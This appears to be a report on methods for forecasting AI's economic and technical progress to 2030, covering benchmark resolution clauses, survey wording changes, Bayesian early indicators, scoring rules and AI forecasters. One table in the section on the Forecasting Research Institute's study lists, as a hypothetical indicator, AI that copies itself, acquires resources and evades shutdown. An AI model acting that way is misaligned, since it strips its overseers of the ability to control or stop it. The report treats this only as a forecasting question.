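FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, 48 of which Epoch used for scoring, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of them and changed the scores of several models it had already tested. In June, Epoch released a new version of the whole collection after finding errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for scoring.

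On Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts with play money, the question *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* covers results through the end of 2026. Its rules already provided for a switch to an updated version of the benchmark if that version had "comparable difficulty". In May, traders gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. By September, OpenAI was reporting 98% for Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems.

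Anyone who had bet on a lower score could argue that the new version was not of comparable difficulty. A problem with a wrong official answer is impossible to get right except by making the same mistake, so correcting it makes the test easier without making the mathematics easier. The opposite argument is just as good, since the corrected problems are the ones Epoch had meant to set. The rule should therefore not depend on difficulty:

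> The prediction will be settled using Epoch AI's latest corrected version of the test as of 31 December 2026, even if the corrections made the test easier or harder. Any new problems Epoch adds do not count. The scores used will be those on Epoch's website on 31 January 2027.

The same clause would help with longer forecasts. Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a median forecast of 75% by 2030 for FrontierMath's easier tiers. Epoch found the errors months later, so someone will have to decide which version to use when grading the forecast.

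Adding a clause to a prediction can't help once AI scores near the top of a benchmark, because a score of 98% leaves almost no room to distinguish a good model from a much better one. A forecaster writing about 2030 could instead ask when AI will reach a given score, or use a quantity without a maximum, such as revenue.

### The Census survey: a broader question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any business function", which also covers marketing and accounting. The Economic Innovation Group reports that 10% of firms said they used AI under the old wording in September, and 17.3% under the new wording in November.

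Very little of that jump can be real growth. The share had risen from 4.6% to 10% in about 20 months, roughly 0.3 percentage points a month, so two more months would have added about half a point. The other 6.8 points came mainly from the new wording. A forecast from early 2025 that 20% of firms would use AI by 2026 would have looked almost exactly right in May 2026, when the share was 19.8%, but largely because the survey question had changed.

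The two versions have led to conflicting accounts of the same economy. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old wording to argue that adoption had stalled. AI Frontiers probably also relied on the old wording for its May 2026 claim that AI use was below 10% in most sectors. Under the new wording, even retail, where use is below average, was at about 14%. Poleg's *Firms using AI* avoids the problem by plotting the two versions as separate series with a visible break.

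To settle an old prediction, a forecaster must convert its threshold to the new wording. Multiplying it by 17.3/10 would turn 60% into more than 100%, so it is better to convert the odds. The odds of a firm using AI were 10/90 = 0.11 under the old wording and 17.3/82.7 = 0.21 under the new, or 1.9 times as high. A 20% threshold has odds of 0.25, which become 0.47, or 32%. A 60% threshold becomes 74%. Both converted thresholds are slightly too high because this method counts the half point of real growth as an effect of the wording. The conversion is also right only if the new wording keeps raising the odds by the same factor, which nobody can check without asking both questions at once.

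The survey is due to change again. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that the Bureau plans to add questions on generative AI and on AI's effect on employment to the regular questionnaire. The example at the start, and any other prediction that relies on this survey until 2030, should therefore include a clause such as this:

> The wording of 17 November 2025 applies. If the Bureau changes it, the new threshold's odds equal the old threshold's odds times the odds of AI use in the first result under the new wording, divided by the odds of AI use in the last result under the old wording. If those two results are more than three months apart, the people named above decide whether the conversion is still fair.

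## Choosing early observations that separate the competing views

An early indicator is an observation due well before 2030 whose result should change the forecast for 2030. That result has to be clearly more likely in one kind of world than in another. Even a well-written prediction about 2027 can be useless for this purpose if its result is likely in any case, as another record benchmark score is.

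### What shared evidence can settle

Suppose optimists give a fast-change world a 60% chance and sceptics give it 10%. Both camps think an indicator is 80% likely to occur in that world and 30% likely otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each camp multiplies its odds on fast change by 80/30 ≈ 2.7 if the indicator occurs and by 20/70 ≈ 0.29 if it doesn't.

| | Before | If the indicator occurs | If it doesn't |
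|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Sceptics | 10% | 23% | 3% |
| Gap | 50 points | 57 points | 27 points |

The camps move in the same direction, but the gap between their probabilities grows if the indicator occurs. The optimists' odds stay 13.5 times the sceptics' whether or not it occurs, because both camps multiply their odds by the same number. Enough evidence still brings their probabilities closer together. If five such indicators occurred, each independent of the others within either world, the optimists would reach 99.5% and the sceptics 94%.

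This kind of evidence is much worse at showing which camp had the better judgement. Before the result, the optimists gave the indicator a 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% chance, and the sceptics gave it 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%. If the indicator occurs, the result favours the optimists by 60 to 35, or 1.7 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result favours the sceptics by 65 to 40, or 1.6 to 1.

More indicators can't improve these ratios much. Even proof of a fast-change world would favour the optimists by only 6 to 1, since they gave that world 60% and the sceptics gave it 10%. Proof of the opposite would favour the sceptics by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. A reader who starts out trusting both camps equally should therefore never be more than 86% confident that the optimists are the better guide, or more than 69% confident that the sceptics are. To learn more about whose judgement to trust, she needs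 their forecasts on many separate questions.

### When the camps disagree about the likelihoods

The 6 to 1 limit holds only if both camps agree on how likely the indicator is in each world. Suppose the optimists think hospitals will adopt AI quickly in almost any case, with a 90% chance in a fast-change world and 60% otherwise. The sceptics think licensing and liability rules will almost always prevent this, and put the chances at 20% and 5%. The optimists then give rapid adoption a 78% chance overall, and the sceptics give it 6.5%, a ratio of 12 to 1.

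If hospitals adopt AI quickly, the evidence favours the optimists by 12 to 1, and the optimists' probability rises to 69% and the sceptics' to 31%. If hospitals don't, the evidence favours the sceptics by more than 4 to 1, and the probabilities fall to 27% and 9%. Either result narrows the gap between the camps, from 50 points to 38 in the first case and 19 in the second. This indicator is better at settling the argument because it also tests the camps' theories of how AI spreads.

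Different likelihoods can also make agreement harder. If the sceptics thought rapid adoption equally likely in both worlds, they would stay at 10% whatever happened. The camps may even interpret the same result in opposite ways. Each camp should therefore write down how likely it thinks the indicator is in each world before the result is known. Anyone can then use those four numbers to calculate how far each result should move each camp.

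### An eight-week search for good indicators

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an organised attempt to find indicators that would change people's minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

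Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

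In an adversarial collaboration, opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Participants debated online and in moderated video calls, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 indicators. They then made forecasts on 33 of them, taking at most ten minutes for each, and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

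The participants barely changed their minds. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the response to AI risk from policymakers and the public, which grew after GPT-4's release that spring.

The study examined four possible reasons for the disagreement.

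- **The groups had not understood each other.** Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.
- **They expected different things by 2030.** This explained little. Learning the answer to any one of the questions would remove only about 5% to 10% of the disagreement.
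- **They expected different things in the long run.** The evidence for this was substantial. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups put the chance of severe harm from AI at 40% and 30%, respectively.
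- **They reasoned differently about most things.** The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues observed this pattern but did not test it on subjects other than AI.

### Measuring what an indicator is worth

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Let U be the event people ultimately care about and C the indicator. The distance between a new probability *p* and an old one *q* is

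D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

which is the expected improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score from moving to *p*, if *p* is right. The value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers:

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)).

An indicator can be worth at most as much as learning for certain whether U will happen. When optimists and sceptics share the same likelihoods, the invented indicator is worth 19% of that maximum to the optimists and 15% to the sceptics.

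The value of discrimination is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), which simplifies to

(*a* − *b*) × (log odds of *a* − log odds of *b*).

The value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known. A negative value means the answer is expected to push the two sides further apart. Because the two sides disagree about how likely the indicator is to occur, the calculation takes the geometric mean of their odds. The optimists' 60% and the sceptics' 35% combine to 47%, and the invented indicator is then expected to remove about 18% of their disagreement.

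### The best questions they found

The real questions were much less informative than the invented one. For half of the concerned participants, even their own best question was worth no more than about 5% of the maximum. For the sceptics, the figure was about 10%. The table shows group medians, except in the last column, where the median is over all pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

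| Will this happen by 2030? | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Share of maximum information (concerned / sceptics) | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% / 0.00% | 2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% | 0.57% |
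| American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI pursue intended goals) halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0% | −10.33% |

The METR question was the best at bringing the groups together. One of its two versions was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, so the gap would widen. If METR doesn't find them, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%. The pair's combined probability for the finding is 22%, so they will probably end up closer together, but only because the concerned participant would become less worried.

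Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap should shrink by only about 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7. They appear to get this by applying the 5.35%, which is a reduction in the logarithmic measure, to a gap in percentage points. Weighting the gaps of 30.3 and 19.2 points directly gives an expected gap of about 21.7, a reduction of one point.

The sceptics expected to learn little from the METR question because they thought a positive finding very unlikely. If the concerned group's probabilities for that finding are right, the median sceptic's expected information from the question is about 120 times higher. Recalculating with the other side's probabilities is a good way to find questions to bet on.

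For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people who reason like them would change their minds. This is sensible, since a trusted person's change of mind is a sign that persuasive evidence has appeared. But it is a poor indicator for settling a dispute, because the median sceptic would not react if the alignment researchers became less worried, and neither question specifies what the persuasive evidence would be.

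The alignment question's negative score also depends on how the measure combines the two participants' probabilities. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example pair, the concerned participant's forecast would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried (a yes) and rise to 33.8% if they did not. This participant puts the chance of a yes at 20%, so their expected forecast is still 30%. The expected gap between the two participants widens only because the sceptic puts that chance at just 1%, which pulls the combined chance down to about 5%.

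Some events would change minds dramatically but are too unlikely to make good indicators. The sceptics would raise their median from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters, the second much larger than the first, but they gave this only a 0.25% chance. Such events, which Rosenberg and colleagues call "red flags", are worth agreeing on in advance, but forecasters are unlikely to learn much by waiting for them.

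### Why these results were so weak

A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%. During the study, one sceptic applied this rule to their own forecast. They saw perhaps a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards. That meant the current forecast was too low, so they raised it tenfold.

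The distance between 2030 and 2100 is another reason, and it makes the study a poor guide to indicators for 2030. Average growth of 4% is useless as evidence about extinction, but it is close to the outcome economic forecasters dispute. An observation from 2028 should also be much better evidence about 2030 than one from 2030 is about 2100.

The participants' conditional forecasts may also have been unreliable. The concerned group's median forecast started at 25%. For a world with two escalating AI disasters, their median was 37% when they had at most ten minutes to answer, but 17% when they spent about an hour on the same question. The group also expected most policy changes to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several members lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers were paying more attention to AI.

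With eleven people in each group, chance could easily have changed the order of many questions. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the original participants, with some people appearing more than once. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but most of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

Most of the questions will be settled only in 2030. A question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" can be answered yes before then but not no, so the first answers will mostly be yes. Scoring only those answers will favor the group that gave higher probabilities, usually the concerned group. Some questions, however, can be nearly settled well before their deadlines. For example, if American growth averaged 2.5% a year from 2023 to 2026, it would have to average 5.1% over the next four years for the answer to the 4% question to be yes.

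### Breaking a distant question into nearer ones

A conditional tree divides a distant question into a series of earlier ones. The forecaster estimates the chance of each answer to the first question, then the chance of each answer to the next question given the first, and so on up to the final outcome. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a related project at the institute that uses AI experts' forecasts to build the tree most informative about AI risk.

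In this invented example, a forecaster uses a tree of questions to estimate the chance that the American economy grows by at least 4% in 2030. The first question is whether published data will show by the end of 2027 that AI research sustains its own acceleration. She gives this a 30% chance. The second is whether AI use in health care will be catching up with its use in finance by the end of 2028. She gives this a 50% chance if the first answer is yes and 20% if it is no.

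| AI research sustains its acceleration | Health care is catching up | Chance of this branch | Chance of 4% growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 15% | 15% |
| No | Yes | 14% | 10% |
| No | No | 56% | 4% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives an overall chance of about 12%. A yes to the research question would raise it to 27.5%, and a no would lower it to about 5%. If she learned only the answer to the health care question, a yes would raise it to about 26% and a no would lower it to about 6%. The research question is therefore slightly more informative, and its answer arrives a year sooner.

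The tree also makes her reasoning easier to criticise. A reader who accepts her overall 12% might reject the 40% in the top row, or think that health care will catch up whatever happens in AI research. She can revise one branch without starting again, and the tree shows in advance what her forecast should be after each result.

The main drawback of a forecasting tree is the amount of work. Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of branches, so five questions require 32 final forecasts. Forecasters also get little feedback, because only one branch occurs and the forecasts on the others are never tested. A tree with two or three well-chosen questions is probably more useful than one with ten.

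### Conditional forecasts do not show causes

A forecaster who says "growth will be higher if X happens" may mean that X would be a sign of conditions that produce growth, not that X would cause it. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants interpreted conditions this way. For example, someone may expect more danger if the United States passes AI rules, even if they think the rules would reduce the danger, because they think Congress would pass them only if AI had become alarming.

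Suppose a forecaster gives a fast-change world a 20% chance and expects growth of 6% there and 2% otherwise. She thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will pause AI development in the fast-change world and a 10% chance in the other. In both worlds, a pause would reduce growth by half a percentage point.

A pause would raise her probability of being in the fast-change world from 20% to 56% (0.10/0.18), and her growth forecast would be

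0.56 × 5.5 + 0.44 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7%.

Without a pause, the probability would fall to 12% and her forecast would be about 2.5%. Her forecast is therefore 1.2 points higher with a pause, even though she is certain a pause would reduce growth. An official who read only the two conditional forecasts might conclude that pausing AI is good for the economy.

A pause is still a useful indicator in this example because it is strong evidence of fast change. But to estimate its effect on growth, the official would have to compare growth with and without a pause in the same world. This distinction between evidence and effect matters less for an indicator that nobody controls, such as a test result.

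Economic growth can be an ambiguous sign of catastrophic risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what they would conclude if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would raise their estimates of catastrophic risk because such growth would show how powerful AI had become. Eight would lower them, some because it would suggest that people could control such systems. The other four would not change them. Both groups were divided on this, so learning whether such growth occurred would not have settled the argument, even if everyone had agreed on how likely it was.

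### Indicators for 2027 to 2029

AI Frontiers traces the disagreement about growth to disputes over which tasks AI can do, whether institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate research. For each dispute, it proposes data to watch and describes which way each side expects the data to move, but it sets no dates or thresholds. This report suggests dates and adds a simple threshold for the health care comparison.

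| Result due | Indicator | If AI's effects stay modest | If change is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI use in health care and finance, from the Census Bureau's survey | Health care levels off well below finance | Health care gains at least as many percentage points a year as finance |
| 2028 | Pay of copywriters, nurses and teachers, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Copywriters' pay falls, while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up | Pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining or relicensing could explain |
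| 2028 | Methods sections of scientific papers | Researchers rarely credit AI with a hypothesis or an experimental design | They do so regularly |
| 2029 | Patents per dollar of research spending, and the time from starting research to filing the first patent | The existing trends continue | Patents per dollar rise and the time shortens |
| 2029 | Research output, the number of researchers and the computing power they use | Output follows the number of researchers | Output follows computing power |

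The health care comparison is the most useful for a first check because the survey is published often and the two views predict clearly different results. The pay comparison is weaker because steady pay for nurses and teachers would fit both views for the first few years. The indicator for scientific papers is also limited, since AI can help write a hypothesis without making research more productive. AI Frontiers gives more importance to whether research output starts to follow computing power.

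Patents and clinical trials are slow to reflect change. AI Frontiers wrote in May 2026 that the sceptics were ahead on the evidence so far, but that a lack of visible effects doesn't disprove a theory that predicts long delays. Bayes' rule shows how much a forecaster should update in such cases. Suppose an optimist gives a fast-change world a 60% probability, and thinks a clear rise in patents per dollar by 2029 is only 15% likely in that world and 3% likely otherwise. If no rise appears, she should lower her 60% only to 57%, since she didn't expect one so soon. If one appears, she should raise it to 88%.

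She can't use the same excuse for every indicator. If she thinks health care has a 50% chance of keeping pace with finance in a fast-change world, and a 15% chance otherwise, seeing it fall behind should lower her probability of a fast-change world from 60% to 47%. These data can hardly count against the view of an optimist who expects none of the indicators to show anything before 2030, or of a sceptic who would explain away every positive result as a temporary boom.

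Agreement among several indicators should also count for less if they have a common cause. A recession could slow AI adoption in every sector at once, and rising research output would probably increase both patents and papers. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how their participants would respond to combinations of events, so nobody can add the values of their best questions to calculate how much disagreement those questions would remove together.

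The sceptics who start at 10% move to 23% after observing one indicator that is 80% likely in a fast-change world and 30% likely otherwise. A second indicator with the same likelihoods would move them to 44% if it were independent of the first within each world. But if, once the first has occurred, the second is 90% likely in a fast-change world and 70% likely otherwise, it multiplies their odds by only 90/70 ≈ 1.3, and they end up at 28%.

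## Collecting and scoring the forecasts

Indicators can test two camps' forecasts only if each camp reports the probabilities it believes. Forecasters may be tempted to report bolder numbers to attract attention, or vaguer ones to avoid blame. A scoring rule is a formula that measures a forecast's accuracy against the outcome. A good scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

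### Scoring a probability

The simplest rule fails this test. It scores a forecaster by the distance between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If she believes the probability is 60% and reports 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If she reports 100% instead, her expected score is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so she expects to do better by exaggerating.

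The Brier score squares the distance. Honesty now gives her an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while saying 100% still gives 0.40. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second disappears only when *p* equals *q*.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It also rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. The table applies both rules to the earlier example, in which the optimists gave an indicator a 60% chance and the sceptics gave it 35%.

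| Forecast | Brier, if it occurs | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it occurs | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.43 |

If the indicator occurs, the two camps' logarithmic scores differ by ln(0.60/0.35), or 0.54. This is the logarithm of the 1.7-to-1 ratio by which the result favours the optimists, so adding up the score differences over separate questions adds up the evidence for one camp over the other.

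The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an unlikely event happens. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00 but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The logarithmic score therefore suits questions such as whether growth will reach 30%, where people disagree about how small the probability is. But one surprise can outweigh dozens of ordinary questions under the logarithmic score, so the Brier score is better for a mixed list.

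A single result is weak evidence under either rule. If the true probability is 60%, the optimists' Brier score will be better by 0.06 on average, but on any one question either group could lead by about 0.25. It takes about 60 independent questions of this kind before the optimists' expected lead is twice its standard error.

### Scoring a range

For a quantity such as growth, forecasters can give an 80% credible interval. Its interval score is

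width of the interval + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

Lower is again better.

| 80% interval | Score if growth is 2.5% | Score if growth is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 4% | 3 | 3 + 10 × 2 = 23 |
| 0% to 8% | 8 | 8 |

The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval, so it is 10 for an 80% interval and 20 for a 90% one. With this multiplier, a forecaster minimizes her expected score by reporting the interval she believes. For an 80% interval, raising the upper end slightly adds that amount to the score whatever happens, but reduces the penalty by ten times as much if growth turns out higher. The change is worthwhile as long as she thinks the chance of higher growth exceeds 10%, so she should stop at her 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, the lower end belongs at her 10th.

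The typical economist in Karger's survey gave the narrower interval. It gets the better score whenever growth is between 0.5% and 4.5%, so a forecaster who widens her range just to be safe usually gets a worse score. But a run of good scores doesn't prove that a narrow range was justified. If growth had a 70% chance of being 2.5% and a 30% chance of being 6%, the narrow interval would score better seven times out of ten but have a worse average score, at 9 against 8 for the wider one.

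Forecasts on a logarithmic scale also need to be scored on that scale, or one high outcome will outweigh all the other scores. In the earlier revenue example, the middle scenario's interval ran from 4-fold to 16-fold, which is two doublings. The combined forecast's interval ran from 1.6-fold to 76-fold, or 5.6 doublings. If revenue grows 8-fold, the middle scenario scores 2 and the combined forecast scores 5.6. If revenue grows 64-fold, the middle scenario's score rises to 22, while the combined forecast's stays at 5.6.

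### Carlini's thirty questions

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked his readers roughly 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. For half of them, he asked for the probability of an event, and for the other half, a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. People tend to make such ranges too narrow. Carlini offered to remind participants of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

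*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) appeared less than three months later, too early to grade the answers, but it compared the readers' ranges with one another. One question asked what share of the participants in a programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. The ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could contain the result, whatever it turned out to be. If the readers were well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges should contain the answer over many questions.

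Carlini found the same pattern on all the questions. This is much stronger evidence of overconfidence than a result on one question, which would not be enough because a single surprise can make everyone wrong. His respondents were volunteers who read one website, so the size of the effect may differ in other groups. He had no resolved results to report in 2025, and the 2027 deadline has not passed.

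The interval score can penalize such a range more heavily than one that excludes nothing. Suppose one reader wrote 70% to 85% for the programming contest and another wrote 0% to 100%. If AI beats 99% of participants, the first reader scores 15 + 20 × 14 = 295 and the second scores 100. Experts may be less prone to this error. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 90% ranges from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and found only one miss at that point, although its author became more doubtful about the researchers' accuracy after a later survey.

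### What each method costs and whom it selects

The table's prices for superforecasters come from Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The prices for a contest come from Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, and the prices for an AI forecast come from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

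| Method | Cost | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | About eight hours of each person's time in Karger's survey | The 3% of the experts contacted who finished it |
| Superforecasters | Sometimes over $10,000 and a week for one forecast | People with good records, mostly on short-term questions |
| Open contest | $13,000 in prizes for about 35 questions | Volunteers and AI systems |
| Prediction market | Nothing to read the price; traders risk their own money | People who expect to profit |
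| Public bet | The stakes | Two people who disagree and trust each other to pay |
| AI forecaster | $8 and five minutes in one trial | No people, though someone has to write the question |

Experts know most about the subject, but they have little reason to spend a day on a survey unless they care about the result. A standing panel such as that of Murphy and colleagues at least lets researchers follow the same people over time. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) finds limited evidence that superforecasters' advantage extends to technical subjects such as AI or to distant dates.

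Organisers should ask every participant for probabilities, rather than whether they agree with a forecast. In a survey that Hadshar describes, about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, that is, by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can't explain such differences, so "agree" evidently means different things to different people.

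Prediction markets give participants a strong reason to be right, but they cover only questions that enough people want to bet on, and they give more weight to people with more money. A public bet between two people costs less to organise but reveals less about their forecasts. Suppose one person thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening and another thinks 35%. The first can pay the second 47.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and each will expect to gain 12.5 cents. An observer learns only that the buyer puts the probability above 47.5% and the seller puts it below.

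The two could learn more by betting on their Brier scores. Each would write down a probability, and the one with the worse score would pay the other $1,000 times the difference. If the event occurs, the person who said 60% receives about $260, and otherwise she pays about $240. Neither can improve their expected winnings by misreporting their probability, because they can't affect the other person's score.

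### Money locked up until 2030

A market price is a poor guide to a probability when traders have to wait years for their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in January 2031 if growth in 2030 exceeds some threshold, and a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Even if the contract were certain to pay, it would be worth only 1/1.04^4.25, or about 85 cents, in October 2026.

On a typical market, a "yes" and a "no" contract together cost $1. If the trader puts the chance of "yes" at 2%, she will pay at most 0.98 × 85 ≈ 83 cents for "no", so she will bet against the event only if "yes" costs more than 17 cents. Every trader could agree on 2% while the price stayed at 15 cents, because betting against the event would earn less than the 4% available elsewhere. This distortion is worst for unlikely events, including those in the most dramatic forecasts for 2030.

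At this interest rate, a price of 50 cents could reflect any shared belief between 41% and 59%, and a price of 15 cents any between 0% and 18%. The best traders have the most reason to stay away, because someone who can earn 20% a year on shorter bets won't correct the 2% contract until its price passes 55 cents. Such returns exist, at least on a small scale. Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, an American prediction market.

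A platform can narrow these ranges by paying interest on stakes. Traders on play-money sites lose no real interest, but points they commit until 2030 still can't go into other bets. A trader who expects to be far richer if explosive growth occurs would also have less use for the winnings in that case, so she may pay less for a "yes" contract on it than her probability implies.

### Scoring before the answer is known

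Some questions resolve too late to reward forecasters based on the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in 2022, when 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. According to Hadshar, the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions.

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict the median forecast of another capable group, and organisers score them by how close they come. If the groups can't coordinate and each expects the other to look for the right answer, a forecaster's best guess at the other group's median is often her own best estimate of the truth.

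Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another group's median rewards agreement, even when everyone shares the same mistake. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 40% likely but expects the other group's median to be 10%. If she is right about the group, reporting 40% gives a squared error of 0.09 and reporting 10% gives zero, so she has an incentive to hide her opinion. If the event then happens, the Brier score for 40% would have been 0.36, far better than the 0.81 for 10%.

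During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%. The spread among AI specialists grew by 35%, though only nine of them answered. The superforecasters may have learned from one another's evidence or learned what others were likely to say, and a reciprocal score can't distinguish the two. Organisers should therefore ask each forecaster for her own probability as well as her prediction of the group's. For 2030, they can mostly avoid reciprocal scoring by scoring early indicators.

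### AI forecasters in late 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that divides up the question, searches for evidence and combines several answers. These systems have improved quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model on ForecastBench, the institute's continuously updated test, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.

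By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters led the highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, but a lead at least that large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. This can't prove that they are equal. The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

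Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their answers, although teams usually do better than individuals. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services. *Not So Fast* also points out that one AI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given.

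Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction sites, and forecasters can see an earlier market price for each. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated the score someone would get by copying that price. The published index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, after an adjustment for difficulty, so a person who always answers 50% gets about 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
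|---|---|
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest. A high rank on these questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement. Scores from different dates aren't comparable, because the index depends on which questions have resolved. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed.

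Metaculus compares AI with people who forecast at the same time, which avoids relying on old human answers. In its early 2026 tournament, it set a team of the best AI systems against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The AI team's average score relative to the professionals was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the difference between the teams was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the score had been −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

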